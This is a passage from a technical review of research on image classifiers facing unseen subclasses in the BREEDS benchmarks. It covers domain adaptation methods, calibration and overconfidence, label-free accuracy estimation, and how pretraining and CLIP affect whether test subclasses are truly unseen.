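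The assumptions are also in tension, because the altered versions have to be varied enough to connect papillons to some seen dogs but not so varied that they connect them to foxes. If an unseen subclass has no seen relative nearby, its group has no source part, r has no upper limit and the theorem doesn't apply. Great Pyrenees could be a difficult case if their closest neighbours among the training images are Arctic foxes.

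### The experiment on Entity-30

Small changes to pixels won't turn a bloodhound into a papillon, so Cai and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 whose features already placed similar images close together. The network had been trained with SwAV, which learns by grouping altered copies of unlabelled photographs. They then fitted it to the labelled source images and continued training with *FixMatch*, an existing method for learning from partly labelled data.

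For each unlabelled image u, FixMatch makes one lightly altered copy and one heavily altered copy. If the network gives some label a probability of at least 95% on the light copy, training pushes it to give the heavy copy the same label. The total loss is

L = L_source + λ · average over u of [ 1(confidence ≥ 0.95) · loss(heavy copy of u, label of light copy) ],

with λ = 10 in this experiment. The network may start by confidently recognising only the papillons that look most like seen dogs. As it learns to give their altered copies the same label, it may become confident about others. The same process can spread mistakes if the network is confidently wrong.

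Cai and colleagues compared FixMatch with two *distribution-matching* methods, DANN and MDD, which are designed to make the features of source and target images similar. All the networks started from the SwAV weights. The spreads are standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.3 |
| DANN | 92.8 ± 0.5 | 61.0 ± 4.6 |
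| MDD | 92.7 ± 0.5 | 64.0 ± 0.3 |
| FixMatch | 90.9 ± 0.2 | 72.6 ± 0.5 |

FixMatch beat the better of the two by 8.6 points and cut the accuracy drop from 35.2 points to 18.3, while lowering accuracy on the source by only 1.0 point. It would therefore raise a classifier's overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the images showed these new subclasses. For the best result from adversarial training, that threshold is 76%.

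About half of FixMatch's lead over MDD comes from *distribution alignment*, which pushes the network's predictions on the target towards the class proportions of the labelled source. Without it, FixMatch reached 68.5%, 4.5 points ahead of MDD. The adjustment suits Entity-30 by design, because every superclass has about the same number of images in the source and the target, but new photographs from a forest may not match the source's proportions.

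The comparison slightly favours FixMatch in other ways. Its network trained for 30 epochs on the source and then 30 more with FixMatch, while the others trained for 30 in total. Cai and colleagues also tried three values of λ for FixMatch but used default settings for DANN and MDD. These differences may account for some of FixMatch's 15.9-point gain over training on source images alone, but probably not all of it.

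Even that baseline doesn't test on unseen subclasses, because SwAV had trained without labels on all of ImageNet, including photographs of the target subclasses. Cai and colleagues also describe their version of Entity-30 as randomly generated, so its split may differ from the published one. For both reasons, their 56.7% isn't directly comparable with the 51.2% from 2020.

### Why matching distributions can fail

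DANN trains a second, smaller network to tell from the features whether an image comes from the source or the target. The main network learns to classify source images while making this second task difficult:

main loss = source classification error − λ · error in telling source from target.

If the features of the two sets become indistinguishable, a last layer that works on one seems likely to work on the other, but this isn't guaranteed because the method matches the sets only as a whole. It could give unseen dogs the features of seen foxes and unseen foxes the features of seen dogs. The two sets would then match perfectly, and the classifier would get all of those target images wrong.

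The theory behind these methods allows for this failure. It shows that target error is at most the sum of the source error, the difference between the two distributions, and the lowest combined error that a single classifier could achieve on both. Distribution matching reduces the first two terms, but the third can grow at the same time, and the algorithm can't measure it without target labels.

Matching works better when source and target differ mostly in style, such as colour photographs against grey ones, because removing that difference leaves the objects intact. But the difference between papillons and bloodhounds is in the animals themselves, and a network that discards it may also discard what separates dogs from foxes. Even so, DANN and MDD improved on source-only training on Entity-30.

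### Learning features without matching

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Connect, Not Collapse* that a network can do well without matched features. They first used *contrastive pretraining*, which trains the network on unlabelled source and target images together to give altered copies of one photograph similar features and copies of different photographs different ones. They then trained it on the labelled source images. On Living-17 and Entity-30, this did about as well as, or better than, strong adaptation methods based on distribution matching and self-training.

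Their explanation fits in a toy example with four kinds of image. They use clocks and butterflies, but the argument is the same for seen dogs, seen foxes, unseen dogs and unseen foxes. Aggressive crops and colour changes can make two different images look alike, which connects them. Let ρ be the strength of the connection within each kind, α between seen and unseen members of one superclass, β between the two superclasses on the same side of the split, and γ between images that differ in both respects. (This γ is unrelated to the teacher's margin.) Apart from a constant, the features can then vary in three ways, each with its own strength:

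| What the feature separates | Strength |
|---|---|
| dogs from foxes | ρ + α − β − γ |
| seen from unseen | ρ + β − α − γ |
| seen dogs and unseen foxes from the other two | ρ + γ − α − β |

Pretraining keeps the strongest features. If there is room for only the constant and two others, it drops the third feature exactly when α and β are both larger than γ. This helps because the third feature separates dogs from foxes perfectly among source images but gives the opposite answer on the target. Of the remaining features, only the first differs between the seen dogs and foxes, so a classifier fitted to them uses it and also works on the unseen animals. The second feature doesn't interfere.

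To check the condition on Living-17, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered images in one of these groups from altered images in another. A higher error, in percent, means the two groups are more alike.

| Groups to tell apart | Original images | DANN features | SwAV features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same superclass, seen and unseen (α) | 36.6 | 18.0 | 12.7 |
| Different superclasses, same side (β) | 21.4 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
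| Different superclasses, different sides (γ) | 19.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

In the original images, α is far above γ, but β exceeds γ by only 1.9 points, so that half of the condition barely holds. The other columns support the claim about matching. Seen and unseen members of a superclass are easier to tell apart in the SwAV features than in DANN's, although pretraining competes with DANN on accuracy. On DomainNet, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other styles, ratios of these connection strengths accounted for 78% of the variation in target accuracy. That is good evidence for the theory on changes of style, and the test would be worth repeating across many BREEDS splits.

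### When the class proportions also change

All these experiments use targets in which every superclass is about equally common. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) dropped that condition and compared 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets, including all four BREEDS tasks. They left the source unchanged and drew new class proportions for the target at several levels of severity. The comparison covers 560 pairs of source and target and more than 30,000 trained models, which makes it much broader than the test on Entity-30.

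Across the benchmark, popular methods often beat source-only training when the superclass proportions were the same in the source and target. The gains shrank as the proportions changed more, and under severe changes many methods did worse than source-only training. If dogs make up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, perfectly matching the features would make at least 20% of the target images, all of them dogs, look like other superclasses. FixMatch with distribution alignment has a similar weakness because it pushes the network to label too few images as dogs.

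The comparison also includes *test-time adaptation*, which changes only a few parameters of a trained network. One such method, BN-adapt, standardises the network's features using averages and spreads recalculated from the target images. This can correct for a general change in brightness, but if the target images are mostly of dogs, it may also subtract some of the features that identify dogs.

Garg and colleagues propose two corrections that work with almost any of these methods. During training, they draw equally from every class in the source, and equally from every *predicted* class in the target. Afterwards, they estimate the target's true class proportions p̂ and adjust the network's probabilities f:

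f′_j = p̂_j f_j / Σ_k p̂_k f_k.

For example, if a network assigns a photograph a 50% probability of being a dog and 30% of being a bear, but bears make up an estimated 30% of the target and dogs only 2%, the adjusted answer is "bear". When the proportions changed a lot, the two corrections together often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy, and they changed it by less than 0.5 points when the proportions stayed the same. With them, FixMatch, BN-adapt and a variant of DANN clearly beat source-only training, but methods designed specifically for changing proportions often didn't.

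These gains are for the benchmark as a whole. BREEDS is a hard case for the second correction because Garg and colleagues assume that the images within each class change only a little between source and target, whereas in BREEDS they change completely. A common way to estimate the class proportions is to measure which classes the network confuses on held-out source images, then use those confusions to correct its predicted counts on the target. But a ResNet-50 that gets 92% of seen animals right and 58% of unseen ones doesn't make the same confusions on both. If it labels many Great Pyrenees "fox", the estimate may include too many foxes, and the adjustment will then make the network even more likely to answer "fox".

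Garg and colleagues also point out that many earlier researchers chose their settings by accuracy on labelled target images, while claiming that their methods needed no target labels. Here too, settings can fairly be chosen using held-out source images or unlabelled target images.

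## How confident models are on unseen subclasses

Mistakes on unseen subclasses do less harm if the classifier has low confidence in them, because a biologist could then accept the confident answers and send the other photographs to a specialist. Su and colleagues tested whether confidence can be used this way with the networks they had trained to measure accuracy drops.

### Confidence and calibration error

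A classifier assigns a probability to every superclass. Its *confidence* in an image x is the largest of these:

c(x) = max_j p_j(x).

A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure how far a network is from this, one sorts the images into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The *expected calibration error* is the average difference, weighted by the number of images:

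ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a network classifies 100 photographs, which are split into two bins by confidence. In the first bin, of 60 photographs, its average confidence is 95%, and it gets 48 right, or 80%. In the second, of 40, its average confidence is 60%, and it gets 22 right, or 55%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. This equals the difference between overall confidence (81%) and overall accuracy (70%), because the network is overconfident in both bins. If it had got 26 right in the second bin, it would be underconfident there, and the calibration error would still be 11 points, but the difference between overall confidence and overall accuracy would shrink to 7.

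### Confidence falls much less than accuracy

Su and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. These are their results for ResNet-50, or ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, all in percentage points:

| Dataset | Accuracy drop | Confidence drop | Calibration error, seen | Calibration error, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 39.9 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| ImageNet-25 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 32.4 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 27.6 |
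| Non-living-26 | 38.6 | 16.2 | 4.4 | 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 12.6 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 19.3 |

On the unseen subclasses of Living-17, the network's average confidence is 84.4% and its accuracy is 56.8%. The 27.6-point difference equals the calibration error, so practically all of the calibration error is overconfidence.

Calibration error is higher on unseen subclasses than on seen ones for all 22 combinations of dataset and architecture. It ranges from 2 to 22 points on seen subclasses and from 9 to 46 on unseen ones. The increase is smallest for AlexNet on iNaturalist (5.1 points) and largest for ViT-B/16 on Living-17 (28.0). Su and colleagues write that confidence barely follows accuracy, which slightly overstates the result, since confidence falls between 21% and 44% as far as accuracy does, depending on the dataset and network.

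They also write that ViT-B/16 has the largest increase on all three tasks made from ImageNet, but their figures show a slightly larger one for ConvNeXt-T on Non-living-26, at 24.8 points against 24.5. Although these two designs are the newest, they are no better calibrated on unseen subclasses than the ResNets.

Calibration error can depend on where the bins begin and end, especially when most images fall into one bin. On ImageNet-25, half the images of unseen subclasses fall into the top bin, with a confidence above 93%. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with equal numbers of images in each bin, and the increases changed by at most 0.7 points. Two measures that don't use bins also got worse in all 22 cases. One was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the superclasses and averaged over images.

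These results again come from single training runs, but increases of around 20 points are too large to be chance. The narrow range of models is a more serious limitation, since all of them are image classifiers trained from random weights. Pretraining reduces the overconfidence but does not remove it.

Two studies had measured calibration on BREEDS before Su and colleagues called calibration on unseen subclasses unexplored. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) included Living-17 and Entity-30 among its eight tasks. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compared average confidence with accuracy on all four BREEDS tasks. For a ResNet-50 on the unseen subclasses of Living-17, the two differed by an average of 38.6 points. This gap is larger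 than the 27.6 points reported in 2026, probably in part because most of the 2022 test sets also contained damaged images.

### Whether low confidence picks out the errors

An overconfident network could still be useful if its wrong answers had lower confidence than its right ones. The biologist would only need a stricter threshold. To test this, Su and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is the *AUROC* for detecting failures, which is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness. For ResNet-50 on Living-17, it falls from 0.928 on seen subclasses to 0.748 on unseen ones. It falls by a similar amount on the other datasets except iNaturalist, where it goes from 0.895 to 0.846.

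Their second measure, *AURC*, is the error rate among the answers the biologist accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds. Lower is better. On Living-17 it rises from 0.014 to 0.248, almost eighteenfold, but this exaggerates the loss of information. If e is the overall error rate, a network that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have

AURC = e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e).

With ResNet-50's error rates, that ideal value also rises about eighteenfold, from 0.006 to 0.111. The additional errors would therefore produce such an increase even with a perfect ranking. The fall in AUROC is better evidence that the ranking got worse.

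*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) had already found the same problem on Entity-13. With ordinary confidence as the score, the AURC of a convolutional network rose from 0.008 on seen subclasses to 0.175 on unseen ones. Ten other scores gave values between 0.167 and 0.188 on the unseen subclasses, so none came close to solving the problem. Some of these scores averaged 50 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and one came from an extra component trained to predict errors. The results for this network average only two runs, so small differences between scores mean little.

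Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can distort these results. Computers round very high probabilities to exactly 1, so the images that receive them can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on the ordinary Entity-13 test, rounding at the usual 32-bit precision affected about half of the cases and lowered AUROC from 0.944 to 0.889. They recommend converting the network's raw scores to 64-bit numbers before calculating probabilities.

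### The comparison with damaged images

Networks are often overconfident when test images differ from training images. Su and colleagues tested whether new subclasses are a special case by comparing them with the image damage used in ImageNet-C. They applied all 15 types of damage, at all five levels of severity, to their own test images of *seen* subclasses, so the clean and damaged sets show the same objects.

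A fair comparison needs damage that lowers accuracy as much as the new subclasses do, because a larger loss of accuracy would normally come with a larger loss of confidence. None of the five levels is likely to match exactly, so they interpolated between levels. Suppose fog lowers accuracy by 28 points and confidence by 15 at level 3, and accuracy by 38 and confidence by 21 at level 4. The accuracy drop to match on Living-17 is 32.4 points, which is 44% of the way from 28 to 38. The matched loss of confidence is then 15 + 0.44 × 6, or 17.6 points.

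They did this for every type of damage whose five severity levels span the required loss in accuracy, and averaged the results. Fourteen types qualified on ImageNet-25 and eleven on each BREEDS task. Only three qualified on iNaturalist, where most types lowered accuracy too much even at the mildest level.

| Dataset | Confidence lost to damage | Confidence lost to new subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
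| Living-17 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 17.3 | 9.9 |

New subclasses thus lower confidence a little over half as much as damage that causes the same number of errors. The comparison is careful, since nobody hand-picked a convenient type of damage, but it covers only ResNet-50. On Living-17, the network becomes overconfident in both cases, but more so on new subclasses, which widen the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 23 points, compared with about 13 for damage.

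### Correcting the confidence afterwards

The standard correction is *temperature scaling*. A network computes a raw score z_j for each superclass and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by one number, T:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

For example, raw scores of 4 for "dog", 2 for "fox" and 1 for "wolf" give "dog" a probability of 84%. With T = 2, it falls to 63%. The answer is still "dog", so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers normally choose the T that gives the correct labels of some held-out images the highest probability.

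*Vector scaling* is more flexible because it multiplies each superclass's score by a separate factor and adds a separate constant. Su and colleagues fitted both methods to held-out images of seen subclasses. Each cell gives ResNet-50's calibration error on seen subclasses, then on unseen ones.

| Dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 / 21.7 | 1.4 / 17.8 | 1.0 / 16.6 |
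| Living-17 | 4.5 / 27.6 | 2.2 / 19.6 | 3.7 / 25.3 |
| Non-living-26 | 4.4 / 26.5 | 1.6 / 18.7 | 3.4 / 25.0 |
| iNaturalist | 10.3 / 19.3 | 1.4 / 8.3 | 4.8 / 12.5 |

Temperature scaling is worth doing, since it takes almost no compute and reduces the calibration error on unseen subclasses by 18% to 57%. But on Living-17 the error after scaling is still 19.6 points, about nine times the error on seen subclasses.

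Su and colleagues suggest that vector scaling does worse than temperature scaling on unseen subclasses because it overfits the seen ones. The table supports this only partly. On ImageNet-25, vector scaling does better on both seen and unseen subclasses. On the other three datasets, it does worse even on new images of seen subclasses. Temperature scaling is a special case of vector scaling, so a complete fit of vector scaling should do at least as well on the held-out images used for fitting. Either vector scaling overfitted those images or the fitting stopped too early.

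Su and colleagues also fitted T on labeled images of unseen subclasses to find out whether any single temperature could work. The best values were about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for seen subclasses, and they reduced the error on unseen subclasses to between 2 and 5 points. The same temperatures raised the error on seen subclasses to about 10 points. A user would have to know which images show unseen subclasses to apply the right temperature to each. Even then, temperature scaling would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it changes how high the confidences are but hardly affects their order.

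Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in a study of 420 networks, where better calibration on shifted images often meant worse calibration on ordinary ones. For a single network, their most effective strategy was to add a few photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for fitting the correction. Textures have no correct superclass, so confident answers on them presumably push the correction towards lower confidence. Averaging several networks also helped, and worked best when each was corrected first, without the texture images. These conclusions cover all eight tasks together, most of which involve changes such as a new scanner or location, so the strategies still need a separate test on unseen subclasses.

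### Recognising that a subclass is new

Su and colleagues tried three scores that might identify images of unseen subclasses:

- The first is low confidence.
- The second is the *energy score*, −log Σ_j exp(z_j), which is high when all the raw scores are low.
- The third is the *Mahalanobis distance* from the image's features to the nearest class average, measured relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction.

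The AUROC here is the probability that a random image from an unseen subclass gets a higher novelty score than a random image from a seen one, so 0.5 is chance. For ResNet-50 on Living-17, the AUROC is 0.72 for confidence, 0.70 for energy and 0.46 for Mahalanobis distance. Values are similar on Non-living-26 and ImageNet-25. On iNaturalist, the AUROC for confidence is only 0.56.

An AUROC of 0.72 is of little practical use. On ImageNet-25 and BREEDS, a threshold that flags 5% of images of seen subclasses for low confidence catches only 12% to 16% of images of unseen ones. If one photograph in ten showed an unseen subclass and the threshold caught 14% of them, only about a quarter of the flagged photographs would be of unseen subclasses.

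Part of this signal could come from errors, which are more common on unseen subclasses and tend to have lower confidence. Su and colleagues checked this by keeping only correctly classified images. The AUROC for confidence on Living-17 fell only from 0.72 to 0.70, so the new subclass itself slightly affects confidence.

They explain the Mahalanobis result by suggesting that training on superclass labels removes the differences between subclasses. A network trained to give bloodhounds and Pekinese the same label learns similar features for both, and an unseen breed's features then fall among theirs. The explanation also has to cover the images that the network gets wrong, which would lie close to the average of the wrong superclass. It is plausible, and it is easy to test because the same team had already trained networks to tell the seen subclasses apart before adding a superclass layer.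 If the explanation is right, Mahalanobis distance should work better on those networks' features.

### The number of seen subclasses

Overconfidence varies greatly between superclasses. On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50's calibration error on unseen subclasses is 2.2 points for dogs, 60.0 for bears and 80.6 for big cats. Overconfidence on unseen subclasses tends to be lower in superclasses with more seen subclasses (rank correlation −0.82). In a regression that included both the number of seen subclasses and accuracy on them, only the number helped predict overconfidence.

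This follows largely from the accuracy result, because a superclass that loses more accuracy while confidence stays high becomes more overconfident. As with accuracy, the number of seen subclasses does not reliably predict the result for any one superclass. Fish and vegetables have the same number of seen subclasses, but the calibration error is 7.0 for fish and 27.5 for vegetables.

Su and colleagues varied the number of seen subclasses while keeping the number of images fixed. Calibration error on unseen subclasses was 32.5 points with one seen subclass, 32.2 with two, 27.8 with three and 25.8 with four. More variety in training reduced the error, but only clearly from the third subclass on. The second subclass raised accuracy by almost ten points and left calibration error nearly unchanged, so confidence must have risen by about as much as accuracy.

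### Estimating accuracy without labels

Someone who has unlabelled photographs of new subclasses may want to know how accurate the classifier is on them. If the network were calibrated, its average confidence would be a good estimate. Garg and colleagues developed a method for networks that aren't, called *average thresholded confidence*:

1. Measure the network's error rate on held-out source images.
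2. Find the threshold at which the same share of those images has a lower score. The score can be confidence or Σ_j p_j log p_j, which is highest when one superclass gets all the probability.
3. Estimate the error rate on the target as the share of unlabelled target images below the threshold.

If the network gets 8% of source images wrong, the method sets the confidence threshold so that 8% of them fall below it. If 30% of the target images fall below it, the estimated target accuracy is 70%. The estimate is right when the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it. Confident errors on unseen subclasses add wrong answers above the threshold, which makes the estimate too high.

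The table gives the average error of three estimates for ResNet-50, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the source. *Disagreement* estimates the error rate as the share of images on which two separately trained networks give different answers.

| Task | Average confidence, unseen | Disagreement, unseen | Thresholded, unseen | Thresholded, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
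| Entity-30 | 25.0 | 23.2 | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| Living-17 | 24.9 | 22.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Non-living-26 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 15.7 | 10.3 |

These are averages over 99 test sets for each kind of subclass, and 95 of those sets consist of artificially damaged images. The thresholded estimate is clearly the best of the three, but in every task it is less accurate on unseen subclasses than on seen ones.

Another approach is to learn the relation between confidence and accuracy from labelled examples of other shifts. Garg and colleagues fitted this relation to shifted images of seen subclasses, most of them damaged, and applied it to unseen ones. On Living-17, this reduced the error of a confidence-based estimate from 24.3 points to 13.7, which was still larger than the thresholded method's error. The matched comparison by Su and colleagues suggests that the remaining error arises because damage lowers confidence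 more than new subclasses do for the same loss of accuracy. A relation learned from damage therefore overestimates accuracy on unseen subclasses.

No method of estimating accuracy without labels can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that target accuracy can be determined without labels only if the source data, the unlabelled images and the assumptions about the shift are together enough to determine the correct labels. For example, moving the ear of corn in Entity-30 from "fruit" to "vegetable" could change the measured accuracy, but not an estimate made without labels.

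Later methods have reduced the error. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) compares eight estimators, whose average errors on the unseen subclasses of Entity-13 range from 5.5 to 29.6 points.

A small labelled sample gives a useful comparison for these figures. If the true accuracy is 57%, as for ResNet-50 on Living-17, labelling n random target photographs gives an estimate with an average error of about 0.8 · √(0.57 × 0.43 / n). With 15 photographs that is about 10 points, the same as the thresholded method's error on Living-17. About 50 photographs would match the best estimator on Entity-13. If a specialist is available to identify that many animals, it is better to label a sample before relying on an estimate without labels.

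## Pretrained models and whether the test subclasses are still unseen

Most people who need an image classifier download a network already trained on a large image collection and adapt it. This greatly raises accuracy on BREEDS, but every BREEDS subclass is also an ImageNet class. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already trained on about 1,300 photographs of papillons, even if papillons are held out of the BREEDS training set.

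How much this matters depends on what came with the photographs:

- *Images only.* Methods such as MoCo-v2 and SwAV learn from unlabelled photographs. The network may have good features for papillons, but nobody has told it what they are.
- *Images with fine labels.* An ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier has learned to answer "papillon". It has never had the label "dog" for these pictures.
- *Images with text.* CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions from the web. It has probably met papillons together with their name, and some of the captions probably called them dogs, which is the answer the test asks for.

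In all three cases, target accuracy measures whether the network already had useful features for papillons, and whether training on bloodhounds and Pekinese preserved those features and connected them to the label "dog". It no longer measures whether photographs of those two breeds are enough to learn a rule that covers papillons. Anyone who adapts a downloaded network also needs to know whether useful features were there and survived training, but a good result is weak evidence that the network would recognize a species missing from the pretraining images.

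### Fine-tuning and linear probing

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of adapting a pretrained network. *Full fine-tuning* adds a randomly initialized last layer and adjusts every weight. *Linear probing* freezes the network and fits only the last layer. Unlike the last-layer retraining described earlier, it uses only source images, so its training data contains no labelled papillons. The third method starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes all the weights from there.

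For Living-17 and Entity-30, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2 on unlabelled ImageNet-1K, and they chose all settings by accuracy on held-out source images. They repeated the Living-17 experiment with two CLIP models. Each cell shows source accuracy, then target accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Task and starting weights | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
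|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Entity-30, MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
| Living-17, CLIP ResNet-50 | 94.7 / 67.3 | 94.7 / 78.6 | 95.6 / 77.0 |
| Living-17, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 97.8 / 81.5 | 97.5 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 86.1 |

All of these beat the ResNet-50 that Santurkar and colleagues trained from random weights, which reached a target accuracy of 58.2% on Living-17 and 51.2% on Entity-30. With MoCo-v2 weights and linear probing, the accuracy drop on Living-17 shrinks from 34.2 points to 14.3. On Entity-30 it is still 27.4 points, so pretraining on the target photographs without labels falls far short of removing the drop.

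Full fine-tuning has the lowest target accuracy in every row, and source accuracy does not predict this. With the CLIP ResNet-50, full fine-tuning and linear probing both reach 94.7% on the source, but fine-tuning is 11.3 points lower on the target. Probing followed by fine-tuning has the highest source accuracy in all four rows and stays within 1.6 points of linear probing on the target, so choosing a method by source accuracy would have worked well here.

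### Why fine-tuning can spoil good features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v · Bx, where B computes the features and v is the last layer. The gradient of the training error with respect to B is a weighted sum of training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in directions that occur in the training data, but the same v is applied to every input.

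For example, suppose an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, which the last layer only has to multiply by 2. In all the training images, x₂ is zero. Linear probing learns the weight 2 and is correct on every image. Full fine-tuning starts with a last-layer weight of zero and adjusts the weight and the feature together. With very small steps, it ends at a weight of about 1.25 and a feature of 1.60x₁ + x₂. Since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2, the outputs for the training images are correct, but an image with x₁ = 0 gets 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂. If linear probing comes first, the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

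The general theorem covers the linear network throughout training, so stopping early can't fix the problem. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the target error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. The theorem requires good features for both the source and the target, and Kumar and colleagues say one way to get them is to pretrain on inputs that cover both. Exposure to target inputs during pretraining is therefore part of their design. They also point out that the pretraining on ImageNet used no target labels.

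The evidence from real networks mostly fits. As a check, Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by target accuracy, and fine-tuning still did worse than probing on Living-17, at 78.6% against 82.4%. Two methods that protect the features also helped. Training the last layer with a learning rate ten times that of the other layers raised the target accuracy of fine-tuning from 77.7% to 80.4%, and penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%.

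Their direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. Fine-tuning on Living-17 moved the features of source images by an average of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The source features moved farther, as predicted, but the target features still moved 89% as far. In the theory, target features stay fixed in any direction missing from the training data. The features of papillons and bloodhounds share many directions, so the linear model is at best a rough description of a ResNet.

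The advantage of probing also depends on the features. Weights from MoCo-v1, an older method, scored 10% worse on ImageNet, and with them fine-tuning beat probing by 71% to 66% on the target subclasses of Living-17. These results are from 2022, and the ViT-B/16 was the largest public CLIP model that Kumar and colleagues could find. They expected the gap between the two methods to grow as pretraining improved, but someone using a newer model should run both.

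### Image-text models without any training images

CLIP can also classify photographs without further training. It converts the photograph and a sentence for each label, such as "A photo of a dog", into lists of numbers, then chooses the label whose list points in the direction most similar to the photograph's.

Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, tested whether this works better with more specific names. Their method replaces each superclass with a list of subclasses, multiplies each subclass's probability by that of its superclass, and predicts the superclass of the subclass with the highest product. They used a large CLIP vision transformer, ViT-L/14, and tried three sources for the lists. One was GPT-3, a language model, which generated ten possible subclasses for each superclass.

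| Task | Superclass names only | GPT-3's subclasses | All ImageNet classes under the superclass | The task's own subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| Non-living-26 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Entity-13 | 77.5 | 78.1 | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| Entity-30 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 86.7 | 88.9 |

The last column is good evidence that CLIP has learned to recognize many of these subclasses by name, so it would make little sense to call them unseen. There are also no source images to train on, so the distinction between source and target no longer applies. Novack and colleagues average over the different test sets of each task, so their figures aren't comparable with the target accuracies above.

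In the table, the true subclass names add 18.6 points on Entity-30 but only 2.7 on Living-17. CLIP has to classify an acorn as a fruit when it is given only superclass names, but with subclass names it only has to recognise an acorn, because the lookup table supplies "fruit". Some of CLIP's errors on the Entity tasks therefore probably occur because it groups objects differently from the benchmark. GPT-3's lists add at most 1.9 points, perhaps because they omit unexpected subclasses, such as buckeyes under "fruit".

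A model's score on subclasses also depends on how it is queried. *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (2024) tested whether CLIP could name both the superclass and the subclass of BREEDS images. With prompts that combined the two names in one phrase, CLIP chose the right pair for about 1% of images, close to chance. With the paper's own query method, the same model chose the right pair for 22% of images and had it among its first five guesses for 50%. A low score with one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a subclass is new to the model.

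More recent studies that use BREEDS need the same care. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) tests on Living-17 and Entity-30 after drawing samples of only 4, 8 or 16 source images. With so few images, most of what a model uses to recognise a dog has to come from earlier training. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses all four BREEDS tasks and tests seen and novel subclasses separately to isolate the effect of the novel ones. This works only if the model wasn't trained on the novel subclasses earlier.

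Wang and colleagues group classes using the BREEDS method, but all three of their models had already been trained on ImageNet. This suits their question about changing proportions, but it also shows that a paper can cite the BREEDS method without testing any unseen subclasses.

### A test outside the pretraining classes

Su and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in 2026. The unseen subclasses of ImageNet-25 occur only in the full ImageNet collection, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K was not trained on them. The team froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, fitted a new last layer for the 25 categories, and compared it with the ResNet-50 they had trained from random weights.

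| Measure | Random weights | Pretrained and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop, in points | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Confidence drop, in points | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in calibration error on unseen subclasses, in points | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, new subclasses | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, damaged images | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for novelty | 0.45 | 0.75 |

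Pretraining barely changed the accuracy drop. It had a clearer benefit for confidence, which fell further on new subclasses, so the network was less overconfident there. After pretraining, confidence fell by about the same amount per point of accuracy lost on new subclasses as on damaged images. More than half of this convergence came from the damaged images, where confidence fell less per point than it had without pretraining.

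The Mahalanobis distance went from useless to moderately useful with the pretrained network. Su and colleagues had suggested that training on superclass labels removes the differences between subclasses, and the improvement fits this suggestion because the pretrained network had learned 1,000 fine labels. The larger variety of pretraining images could also explain the improvement.

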